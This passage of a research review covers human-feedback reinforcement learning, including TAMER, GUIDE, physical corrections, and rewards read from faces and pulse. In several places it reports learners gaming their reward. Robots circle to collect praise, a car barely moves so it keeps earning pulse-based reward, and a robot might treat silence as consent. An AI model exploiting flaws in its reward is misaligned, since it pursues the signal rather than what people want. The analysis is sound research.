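| 80% | 5 better, 2 worse | 0 better, 4 worse | 3 better, 3 worse |
| 100% | 6 better, 3 worse | 3 better, 5 worse | 1 better, 6 worse |

REPaIR helped most when the trainer was wrong in more than half of the states. With a perfect trainer, it usually made the weighted version of TAMER worse. It also needs a correct environment reward to check the labels against, so it can't help a learner whose only reward is a person's reactions.

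The researchers also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup, using feedback from an object detector instead of a person. The gripper completely blocked the detector's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions, so the feedback errors depended on what the robot did. Over five runs each, Advise scored 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 and 1,027 without it at two trust settings. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.44).

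### Late interventions by people and by a program

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied delay in a form of imitation learning. An expert watches the learner and takes over the controls when it makes a mistake, and the learner imitates the expert's actions instead of receiving a reward. Late interventions cause a similar problem to late rewards, because the learner sees how to avoid a crash but not how to avoid the mistake that led to it.

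In their driving tests, the car was simulated, but the experts were real people and their delays were real too. The researchers asked them to tolerate larger mistakes as the car improved, but the experts also reacted late without being asked to. Sometimes they didn't respond in time, and sometimes they saw the mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover.

The experts graded how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 when the car had already crashed or they could no longer save it. The new method used these grades to learn which situations to avoid. On a simulated motorway, its car travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for one that only imitated the experts. It crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for the imitating car. When the researchers replaced the experts' grades with the level of tolerance they had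 asked for, the average distance fell to 706 units.

The driving tests show that a learner can use late human interventions, but they don't measure how much harm the delay does, because the researchers did not train the same car on prompt interventions. They varied delay in a controlled way only in a separate test with a simulated humanoid body. The body was too hard for people to control, so a program acted as the expert. With the same amount of data, a learner that imitated the program earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, a fall of about a fifth from short to long delays.

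### The limits of simulation

Most simulated errors don't depend on what the learner does. The delays in *DQN-TAMER* and the 10 per cent of mistakes in *B-Pref*, for example, are random. Newer work still uses such models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the errors from *B-Pref* to good-or-bad judgements of single clips.

An algorithm that copes with random errors may fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested *RIME* (2024), a method that tries to detect and filter out wrong answers, with simulated teachers that erred more often on certain clips, such as those that looked alike. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some patterns made RIME perform much worse than random errors did, and algorithms with no filter did better than RIME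 in most settings. But other patterns were easier to handle than random errors. In a walking task, for instance, RIME could detect errors more easily if they depended on the force in the robot's joints. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in the mistakes of language models, but this doesn't show that people's mistakes follow them too.

Simulated trainers can also change their standards, but by a formula that the designer chooses. The skipping teacher in *B-Pref* sets its threshold at 10 per cent of the average reward that the current policy earns over the length of a clip. If that average rises from 10 to 40, the minimum reward a clip needs for the teacher to answer questions about it rises from 1 to 4. Lee and colleagues did this because reward scales differ between tasks, not to imitate people. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and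 Taylor, 2026) allows fine distinctions between poor attempts early in training and later merges them into a single low grade, because people adjust their standards over time.

Zhu and colleagues note that most research on human preferences in robotics uses a program in place of people because of the cost. The results can be close, as *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found on seven sets of recorded behaviour, where the learner scored 78.6 on average with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. In one walking task, though, the score fell from 108.1 with the simulated teacher to 90.8 with people. The people were judging recordings, so they couldn't get used to the learner or grow tired of watching it improve. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that results with simulated trainers can differ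 from those with people, and calls for more research on why.

Simulated trainers can make learning look harder than it is. In the Pac-Man study of Advise, the simulated trainer rejected sensible moves that people accepted. Simulated trainers can also hide problems, such as a learner building up praise by going in circles. This was possible with most of the reward models that Knox and Stone's robots learned from real trainers. It can't happen in the DQN-TAMER maze, because any route that returns to its starting cell has as many steps away from the goal as towards it, so the +1 and −1 labels cancel out.

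The simulated trainer in the maze also stops after exactly 30 episodes, however well the learner is doing. A person might leave early out of boredom, or stop giving feedback once the learner seems good enough. The program calculates each label from the distance to the goal, so the learner can earn +1 only by moving closer. The robot car, by contrast, could also earn +1 by driving into a wall and making its trainer laugh.

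## Live training with buttons, sliders and physical force

Researchers have less control with live trainers than in simulation, but they learn what people can teach in practice. Deliberate signals, such as key presses and pointer positions, are the simplest to start with because they need no decoder. If training fails, the cause is more likely to be the trainer, the algorithm or the task than a misread signal.

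### Tetris and Mountain Car with two keys

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER with nine people who trained a Tetris program. The trainers knew that the aim was to clear as many lines as possible, but not how the program learned. At least a quarter of them couldn't program a computer. After two practice runs, each person trained a new program. These new programs cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game.

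Programs that learned without a trainer were much slower, but the best of them ended up far ahead.

| Learner | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER with a trainer | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

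The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER, after 1,000 times as many games. The comparison is rough, because the other results come from different research groups and TAMER's three games exclude the trainers' practice runs. Knox and Stone also tested Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, themselves, and it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

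Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the program further. But 66 lines was probably not TAMER's limit. In the later study by Li and colleagues, where people could train for seven days, programs averaged 927 lines even when trainers saw only the game.

In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three cars for 20 attempts. Knox and Stone compared the results from the second and third cars with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the human-trained cars beat the 3-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and about matched it after that.

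The trainers' results varied a lot. Cars trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. This probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers partly by the same runs they then compared, so luck also affected who was in each group. Technical knowledge didn't seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

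### When the trainer and the robot see different things

A trainer watching a simulation can usually see everything the learner responds to, but this is harder with a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal found this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), when they used TAMER to train a wheeled robot called Nexi. Nexi tracked the distance and direction of an object the trainer moved, and could turn left or right, drive forward or stay still. The trainer rewarded or punished it with two buttons on a presentation remote.

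The only trainer was Knox, who taught Nexi five behaviours. The first, driving up to the object and stopping in front of it, took 27 minutes of active training. The other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each:

- keeping about 60 centimetres from the object, as people do in conversation
- turning away from the object
- turning from side to side unless the object was in front
- moving as if the object behind it were a magnet pushing it away

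Most of the failed sessions happened because the cameras lost track of the object and the trainer didn't notice. Suppose the trainer moves the object to Nexi's left, out of the cameras' range. Nexi still records the object as straight ahead and drives forward. The trainer punishes this, and TAMER learns that driving forward is wrong when the object is straight ahead. Modelling the trainer's reaction time can't prevent this, because TAMER links the punishment to the right action but has the wrong position for the object. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

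Nexi also took a moment to start moving after it chose a new action, so the trainer could be reacting to the previous one. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see it. With the alarm in place, training succeeded for the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions. But by then Knox also had another half-day of practice and a better training strategy, so the alarm may not explain all the improvement.

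### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

In Tetris and on Nexi, the designers chose a few useful measurements for TAMER to learn from. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted people to train a learner that saw only the screen. They tested this on the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The learner received the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in total, and chose an action about 20 times a second.

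A trainer can't give enough feedback in 15 minutes to teach a large neural network from scratch, so Deep TAMER reduces how much has to be learned from feedback. Before the trainer arrives, one network learns to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers, and another network can reconstruct the screens from those numbers. During training, only a small network has to learn, and its task is to predict the trainer's reactions from the numbers. Deep TAMER also stores all the feedback and reuses it, typically making four updates from new reactions and ten from stored ones in 100 steps.

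Deep TAMER assumes that a reaction refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, a window of 76 steps at 20 steps a second. It moves the prediction for each of these steps towards the full reaction, whereas the original TAMER shares the reaction out among the steps. Praise for knocking down the pins therefore also reinforces many steps that had nothing to do with it. This is probably less harmful in Bowling than in a game where the player must constantly change direction.

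Nine people played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new learner for 15 minutes. After 7 minutes, the learners' average score was higher than the trainers' own average, and after 15 it exceeded a professional game tester's score from an earlier study. Six of the nine learners ended up better than their trainers. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms without a trainer learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, several such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

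These results show that people can train a learner to play better than they do, since judging a throw is easier than making one. But the trainers had played only two games, so their own scores were not hard to beat. Another five people trained the original TAMER on the same images and also failed to teach it anything useful. It used a weighted sum of the raw screen data, which is a poor way to represent a game. The comparison shows that TAMER needs good features or a neural network, but it doesn't show how much compressing the screen or reusing feedback helped.

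### GUIDE: feedback from a pointer

Deep TAMER's trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) collected it at every step by asking people to hold a mouse pointer over a scale from bad to good, which gave a number between −1 and 1. GUIDE assumes a constant delay and shifts all feedback earlier, by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure, the learner searches a maze that it can see only in part. In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a moving opponent.

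GUIDE adds the pointer's value to the environment reward and maximises the total future reward with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone found that a learner with such a high discount factor could collect praise forever instead of finishing its task. The rewards in the maze games limit this risk. The learner loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for finding the treasure or catching the opponent. Even if the trainer keeps the pointer at the top of the scale throughout, the praise only offsets this loss, so the learner gains nothing by wandering. Each attempt in Find Treasure also ends after 15 seconds at most.

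Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the games or the algorithm. Each gave feedback for ten minutes per game while a neural network learned to predict that feedback. The network then replaced the trainer for another ten minutes.

In the bowling game, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG, the same learning algorithm without a trainer. In the maze games, its success rate was up to 30 per cent higher, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. After two minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's learners explored the treasure maze more efficiently than DDPG, but DDPG later caught up. The trainers therefore helped mainly by showing the learners early on that exploring was worthwhile.

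Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games. Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer, whereas GUIDE also used the environment reward and took future rewards into account. Either difference could explain the gap, so the result doesn't prove that a pointer is better than buttons.

Before the training, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better learners than the group as a whole. Because Zhang and colleagues selected these people by their test scores and not by their results as trainers, this is better evidence of real differences between trainers than the comparison of the best and worst groups in Mountain Car. The two tests that involved rotating and fitting shapes best predicted success.

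Trainers' reaction speed was related to results in Hide-and-Seek, the fastest-moving game. GUIDE's constant delay may be part of the reason, since it credits feedback from slower trainers to the wrong moment. The researchers chose the delays by trying out the games themselves, so the settings may suit some trainers better than others.

The network that stands in for the trainer saves people's time, but it can repeat their inconsistencies for as long as training continues. Zhang and colleagues showed examples where the network gave sensible feedback on new behaviour. They did not report how well a learner would have done without the network after the trainer left.

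### Pref-GUIDE: from scores to comparisons

A network that predicts a trainer's scores can rank behaviours wrongly when the trainer's standards rise. Suppose a trainer gives 0.8 for exploring in the first minute. By the ninth minute, the trainer gives only 0.1 for exploring and 0.4 for heading straight to the treasure. The network's best prediction for exploring is the average of 0.8 and 0.1, or 0.45, which is higher than the 0.4 for heading to the treasure. The learner therefore goes back to exploring, although the trainer never preferred exploring to heading for the treasure.

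Pref-GUIDE, which Ji and Chen built from GUIDE's recordings, avoids this by comparing only scores given within about five seconds of each other. In the ninth minute, heading to the treasure ranks above exploring because it scored 0.4 and exploring scored 0.1.

A reward model then learns to predict the comparisons. If it assigns rewards r(A) and r(B) to two pieces of behaviour, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers A is

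P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B, the probability that the trainer prefers A is 73 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so a trainer can become stricter about everything without distorting the model. But it also means the comparisons can't determine whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or less than 0. In a task that ends on success, this can bring back the problem of a learner that never finishes.

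Comparisons also produce more training data from the same session. Ten minutes of feedback at two scores a second gives 1,200 scores. Comparing each score with the nine before it and the nine after it gives about 10,800 different pairs. The model can then use each score several times, although the pairs overlap and so don't contain nine times as much information.

Models trained on each person's comparisons worked better than GUIDE's score predictions in all three games when the trainers were the 15 who had done best in the tests. With all 50 trainers, the models did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing scores over short periods corrects for changes in a trainer's standards, but not for a trainer who is inattentive or has misunderstood the game.

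To deal with poor trainers, Ji and Chen had the 50 individual models vote on each pair. If 40 models rate A higher, 6 rate B higher and 4 rate them equal, A gets 42 of the 50 votes, because ties are split evenly, and a final model learns to predict an 84 per cent preference for A. This version did best in all three games, and did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15.

But the vote uses far more human time than GUIDE. In each maze game, the final model learns from 50 ten-minute sessions, or more than eight hours, whereas GUIDE's stand-in learns from a single session. Ji and Chen partly controlled for this by training one model on everybody's data without a vote. That model did better than voting in the bowling game but worse in the two maze games, so the extra data alone can't explain the maze results.

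Pref-GUIDE changes only what happens after the trainer has left, and Ji and Chen tested it without new trainers. The learners continued from where GUIDE's trainers had stopped, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the others. The results show that old feedback can be used better, but they do not show how people would have reacted to the new learners' behaviour.

### Controlling an arm and rewarding it at the same time

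GUIDE's trainers only had to watch and judge, but someone with a robotic arm prosthesis would have to control it while training it. Many modern prostheses respond to electrical signals from the remaining muscles, but learning to use them is hard, and most users can't adjust the controls outside a clinic. If prostheses could learn from their users' approval, users could adapt them to new tasks themselves.

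*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) built on a 2011 study in which Pilarski and colleagues trained a prosthesis controller. The newer study used the arm of a small humanoid robot, Nao, in place of a prosthesis. The robot's right arm moved back and forth, and its left elbow had to learn to copy the movement. A 28-year-old man without an amputation flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the arm while an armband measured his muscle activity. The learner used this signal and the elbow's current angle to adjust the angle about 33 times a second.

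Mathewson and Pilarski compared four kinds of reward over 40,000 steps, or about 20 minutes:

- a fixed reward of 1 when the elbow was within about 6 degrees of the target and −0.5 otherwise
- a graded reward, with a larger penalty for a larger error
- human reward alone, with one key for 1 and another for −0.5
- the fixed reward plus the human reward

Human reward alone led to the largest errors. Adding it to the fixed reward seemed to help, but this is very weak evidence because only one person took part. He also had to concentrate hard, because he was controlling the arm and judging it at the same time.

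The poor result may have had as much to do with delay as with the trainer. Mathewson and Pilarski wanted to spread each key press over several steps, but in their published formula only 1 per cent of the reward remains after one step. The learning algorithm also credits earlier actions, but with each step back the share falls to 30 per cent of its previous value. If the man took 0.2 seconds to react, the action he was judging was about seven steps old and received a share of 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002. Mathewson and Pilarski suggest that errors in this calculation could have contributed to the poor performance. So the result doesn't show that people can't train a prosthesis through rewards alone.

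### Pushes as evidence of what a person wants

A push on a robot's arm can both control the robot and teach it. Robots that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring and then return to its planned path. If such a robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing down until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues designed a robot that treats the push as evidence that its objective is wrong.

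In their model, the person wants the robot to maximise a reward

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the movement, such as how close the mug is to the table and how upright it is. The weights θ are how much the person cares about each feature. The last term is the cost of the person's effort, which grows with the force of the push, u. The robot knows the features but has to work out the weights. It assumes that the probability of a push in situation x is

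P(u | x, a, θ) ∝ e^Q(x, a + u; θ)

where a is the robot's own action and Q is the value of the combined movement, provided that the robot acts correctly afterwards. People are therefore most likely to push in a helpful direction, but sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose the person can either push the mug down or leave the robot alone, and leaving it alone has a value of 1. If the person wants the mug low, pushing has a value of 2, and the formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent, that they push. If the person doesn't care about the height, pushing is wasted effort with a value of only 0.5, and the probability is 38 per cent. A push down therefore roughly doubles the odds that the person wants the mug low, as opposed to not caring about its height.

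Calculating Q for every possible set of weights takes too long on a moving robot, so Bajcsy and colleagues used a simpler method that compares whole paths:

1. Measure the push and bend the rest of the planned path smoothly in that direction. The robot treats the result, ξ_H, as the path that the person wants.
2. Add up each feature along the new path and along the robot's original path, ξ_R. These totals are Φ(ξ_H) and Φ(ξ_R).
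3. Change the weights by a fraction α of the difference: θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].
4. Plan a new path with these weights and continue the task.

Suppose the original path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for keeping the mug upright, and the new path scores 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 1, the weight for closeness rises by 0.5 and the weight for keeping the mug upright stays the same. If the robot later passes a second table, it will stay close to that one too.

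A score of −1 for the original path would give the robot much less information than the push. The mug could be too high, too tilted or too close to the person, and the robot would have to try several other paths and wait for a score on each to find out which. The push shows which feature to change, in which direction and roughly by how much. But the person has to be within reach of the robot and know how to improve its movement, and the designer has to list all the relevant features in advance.

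Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. Participants had to correct how it held a cup, how high it carried the cup above a table, or how close it came to a laptop. In all three tasks, they used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it used impedance control. This is unsurprising, since a robot with impedance control repeats its mistake as soon as the person lets go. The study didn't include a robot that learned from scores, so the advantage of pushes over scores remains theoretical. The researchers also showed participants the movement to teach, and people with their own, vaguer preferences might give less consistent corrections.

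A push can also change something the person didn't mean to. If pushing the mug down also tilts it, its score for staying upright might drop from 0.9 to 0.7. The robot would then lower the weight for keeping the mug upright by 0.2 and could learn to spill the coffee. To avoid this, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot identify the one feature that the person most likely wanted to change and update only its weight (*Physical Interaction as Communication*, 2021). Here, it would choose closeness to the table, which changed by 0.5, and ignore the tilt. A person who wants to change two things then has to make at least two corrections.

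Both methods treat each correction as independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this loses information, because people often need several connected corrections to fix a complicated movement. Someone might push the arm away from a laptop, notice that this raised the mug, and then push the arm back down. A robot that considers only the second push could conclude that the person wants the mug lower than before, when they only wanted to undo a side effect of the first.

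## Training with faces, heartbeat and other bodily signals

Giving feedback by pressing a key or pushing a robot's arm takes repeated effort. People also frown, smile and tense up spontaneously, so a system that could interpret these reactions would get feedback with no extra effort from the trainer. But the same reaction can have different causes. A sensor can accurately measure a faster heartbeat without showing whether it was caused by pleasure, fear or climbing the stairs.

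### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What the sensor records | Rough response time | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial expression | Movements of facial muscles, on camera | Under 2 seconds | Talking, politeness, unrelated thoughts |
| Hand gesture | Position of the hand | About a second | Resting the hand or reaching for something |
| Heart rate | Time between beats | A few seconds | Movement, breathing, caffeine |
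| Blood-volume pulse | Change in the amount of blood in the skin with each beat | A few seconds | Cold hands, finger movement |
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the skin | 1 to 3 seconds before it starts to rise | Heat, exertion, sudden noises |
| Pupil | Width of the pupil | About a second | Light, mental effort |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | About a quarter of a second per look | Difficulty of the text, layout, reading skill |

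The heart, blood vessels and sweat glands all respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) describes how a threat speeds up the heart, opens the sweat glands and diverts blood from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs. These signals therefore mainly measure arousal, or how alert or excited the body is. They are a poor guide to whether the person likes what is happening, since a near miss and a last-minute victory can both make the heart race. Facial expressions are a better guide, but people can control them.

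Slow signals also overlap. If a trainer's skin conductance needs ten seconds to settle after a robot's mistake, a second mistake in that time adds to a level that is already high, and the level alone doesn't show which mistake was worse.

### Learning what a face means from a button

In the *Face valuing* experiments, a simulated gripper had to choose a grip that suited an object and then move forward to grasp it. A camera program located 68 points on the user's face, and the learner used the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth. The learner had no other information, not even which object was in front of the gripper or which grip it had chosen.

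The only reward was the −5 from the user's button, not the user's facial expression. The learner used this reward to find out what each expression predicted. If the user presses the button four times out of five when the gripper moves forward at a neutral face, that move has a value of about −4 for that step alone. Moving forward when the user smiles has a value close to 0, because the user rarely objects. Switching grips carries no penalty, so the learner does best by switching until the user smiles.

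The real learner ended up doing this. The designers didn't have to decide that a smile means approval, so the method should work equally well for a user who shows approval by raising an eyebrow instead.

In the hardest test, each of the 15 attempts used a new object. With the camera, the user pressed the button 137.4 times on average over five runs, or about 9 times per grasp. Without it, the average was 623.6, or about 42 per grasp. But the learner without the camera received only an identity number for each object, so nothing it learned about one object helped with the next. A learner given each object's width would have been a fairer comparison. With only two grips to choose from, the learner without the camera did better, because a few button presses were enough to teach it the right combinations.

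A single, well-trained user judged the chosen grip with deliberate facial expressions, which the system read live. The learner never learned the task itself, so it would still need the user's "go ahead" face no matter how often it picked up the same cup.

*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) replaced facial expressions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is also a deliberate signal. Over three runs of 15 attempts, the learner needed about half as many button presses as one that did not use gestures. However, the learner without gestures had only its current grip as input, so it could not learn which grip suited which object. Alonso's rule also counted every hand position other than a thumbs-up as a thumbs-down, so a resting hand would have registered as disapproval.

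### Spontaneous reactions to a taxi game

For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach. They had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers received its earnings in poker chips, which they later exchanged for a gift card. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a program would learn from them. To provoke reactions, the researchers made the taxi switch at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars.

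Because of the payments, the researchers also knew what every event was worth to the viewer. They could use that value as the label when training a decoder, without deciding in advance what any expression meant.

Two of the researchers marked gestures in the videos without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, most often about 1.5 seconds later. Smiles were common but had no strong link to either, so a rule that counts every happy face as +1, like the one in the DQN-TAMER robot car, would have produced misleading rewards from these viewers. Reactions to losing 1 dollar and 5 dollars also looked much alike, so a face might show that a loss happened but not how large it was.

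Timing was also a difficulty, because viewers were likely to react anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Some reactions came early because viewers could see a crash coming. As with the hints in the kitchen study, a model of reaction times like TAMER's can't handle reactions that come before the event.

The system that Cui and colleagues built works in three steps:

1. Software measures the viewer's facial muscles and head movements in 30 video frames a second.
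2. A neural network looks at the frames after each event and estimates the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.
3. The program combines these estimates to work out which object has which value, and the taxi drives accordingly.

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network gives a probability of 50 per cent to +6, 30 per cent to −1 and 20 per cent to −5. If the program starts with no preference, its belief that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33 to 50 per cent. After three such reactions it reaches

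0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.78

Like Advise, this calculation treats every reaction as independent evidence, so a viewer who grins at each crash could push the program's probability for the wrong answer close to 1.

Cui and colleagues scored the rankings of the three objects on a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse order and random guessing averages 0. Six of the researchers first tried the task, watching the viewers' faces and seeing coloured squares in place of the objects. They averaged 0.21, with individual scores from −0.18 to 0.57, and only one clearly beat chance. The network did significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same viewers (p = 0.002). It generally did poorly on the viewers the researchers had also found hard to read.

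In a live test, ten new viewers watched the taxi while the program updated its estimates from their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one that drove at random. In seven, the program's final estimates favoured values that led to the best driving, but only three sessions produced high confidence that passengers were worth the most. The conditions were poor, since the test took place in people's homes during the COVID-19 pandemic and the viewers were unpaid friends of the researchers, so they had less reason to care about the result.

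The network receives information only about the viewer, not the game, so it can in principle work for other tasks. Fourteen of the original viewers also watched a robot arm sort rubbish, earning $2 for each can it recycled and losing $1 for each wrong item. The researchers averaged the network's output over each of eight arm movements and over all viewers. Ranking the movements by these averages gave a rank correlation of 0.70 with their true order (p = 0.034). This is encouraging, but it shows transfer to a new task, not to new people, and money was at stake in both tasks. The network also only ranked recorded movements and was not used to train the robot.

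Cui and colleagues also tried to predict from faces whether an action was the best one available, and how large its advantage was. None of these models did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because the video hardly changes from one step to the next while the correct label does. The live system therefore detected reactions to gains and losses, not judgements of each action. This was enough for the taxi, which could plan a route once it had a value for each object.

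### Polite smiles

The viewers in the main study sat alone in a room. People may react differently, out of politeness, when the robot's owner is standing next to them. Cui and colleagues cite research that treats facial expressions as a way to manage social situations. A smile can also express frustration or encouragement.

Suppose guests smile after 60 per cent of a robot's successes. They smile after 20 per cent of its spills when alone, but after 50 per cent when their host is present. The host's presence shrinks the difference in smile rates between successes and spills from 40 percentage points to 10, and a learner that gets its reward from smiles needs about 20 times as many reactions to detect it. If kinder guests smile after 70 per cent of spills, the robot gets more reward for spilling than for succeeding. More data doesn't correct this, just as it doesn't correct a decoder that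 makes more mistakes for one action than for another.

A decoder might learn to tell polite smiles from pleased ones, but only if its training data include situations where people smile out of politeness. Neither *Face valuing* nor EMPATHIC tested whether a decoder can learn this distinction. Pulse and sweat are harder to fake than smiles, which is one argument for using them instead.

### A driver's pulse as a warning

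McDuff and Kapoor used the pulse to make a simulated car more cautious. Four licensed drivers each steered the car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. Each heartbeat produces a wave in the sensor's signal, and the wave shrinks when a fright narrows the blood vessels. The researchers scaled the wave's height from 0 to 1, with low values indicating high stress. In one recording, the waves began to shrink before the car hit a wall. A penalty for collisions comes only after the crash, so a signal like this could give the learner feedback earlier.

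The drivers took no part in the reinforcement learning. A neural network had learned to predict the height of their pulse waves from the view through the windscreen, and its prediction r̃ became part of the reward:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the task reward and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a fast turn close to a wall earns 0.9 for speed and has a predicted pulse of 0.2, while slowing down earns 0.3 and has a predicted pulse of 0.8. At λ = 0.25, the fast turn scores 0.375 and slowing down scores 0.675, so the car slows down. At λ = 0.75, the fast turn scores 0.725 and slowing down scores 0.425, so the car takes the turn at speed.

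McDuff and Kapoor tried different weights in three tasks. One rewarded the car for speed, one for distance from its starting point and one for reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and deducted 10 points. They ran each version ten times.

| Weight λ | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (pulse only) | The car learned the tasks less well than with a suitable mix |
| Low | It soon avoided collisions, but tended to make only minimal movements |
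| Middle, such as 0.25 | It learned quickly and also did the task |
| High | It did the task better, but needed longer training |
| 1 (task only) | It learned more slowly than with a suitable mix |

The car's lack of movement at low weights resembles the loops that generous trainers created for Knox and Stone's robots. The predicted pulse is never negative, so the car keeps earning reward while it waits in an open space.

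One remedy was to reduce the influence of the pulse over time. In the speed task, McDuff and Kapoor set λ to 1 − 1/N in attempt N, so the pulse made up the whole reward in the first attempt and 10 per cent of it by the tenth. The car then drove for longer before crashing than it did with a fixed weight of 0.25.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the wall. They replaced its prediction with 1 − e^−d, where d is the exact distance, and the car did worse in both speed and avoiding crashes. The pulse data may therefore have added information beyond distance, although a different formula might have done better.

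It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse. Its errors were much smaller than those of random guesses, but always predicting the driver's average would also do much better than random guessing. The main results also come from one driver's network, which had the largest test error of the four. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks.

The drivers in this experiment never saw the learner drive, so their pulse measured reactions to their own driving, not to the learner's actions. McDuff and Kapoor describe the signal as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. In a narrow maze, arousal usually means danger, so rewarding calm makes sense. In a racing game, where people want excitement, the same reward would teach the car to avoid exciting driving. A designer could avoid this by learning what the pulse means from a few button presses,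 as *Face valuing* did with expressions.

### Comfort and differences between people

Newer work on robots often uses bodily signals to estimate comfort. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Deusto, *Aprendizaje por Refuerzo en Robótica Colaborativa*, González-Santocildes (2026) first trained a simulated robot arm to work next to a human figure. The reward depended on the arm's distance from the figure and on a comfort level from 1 to 10. At low comfort levels, the arm learned to make wider detours.

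He then measured the heart rates of 50 people near a real robot arm. The arm stayed 71 centimetres away on average in one condition and 49 in another, and in a third it also moved 67 per cent faster. He sorted the participants by how much their heart rate changed:

- 50 per cent hardly reacted
- 22 per cent reacted but tolerated the robot
- 28 per cent reacted strongly

For half of these people, a reward based on heart rate would have given the robot almost no information. A steady heart rate also doesn't prove that someone is comfortable, since some people's hearts may react less. The groups that reacted also moved more, and movement raises the heart rate by itself. The three groups may not be natural types, because this kind of sorting divides people into as many groups as the researcher chooses, even if their reactions vary gradually.

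González-Santocildes proposes using the groups to adjust a robot to its user without calibrating it for each person. The robot would still need a way to identify a new user's group. If it misclassified a nervous person as calm, it could come too close and count the lack of complaints as consent.

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) avoids the problem of differences between people by training a separate model for each person to predict their thermal comfort from heart rate, skin temperature and room conditions. Three learning algorithms then used these predictions as a reward for choosing temperature changes, with a penalty for unnecessary ones. The simplest algorithm, which ignores future rewards, achieved the highest predicted comfort. But the algorithms worked in a simplified stand-in for a real room, and the comfort scores came from the same models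 that supplied the reward, so an algorithm that exploited a mistake in one of these models would also have scored well.

### Gaze in reward models for language models

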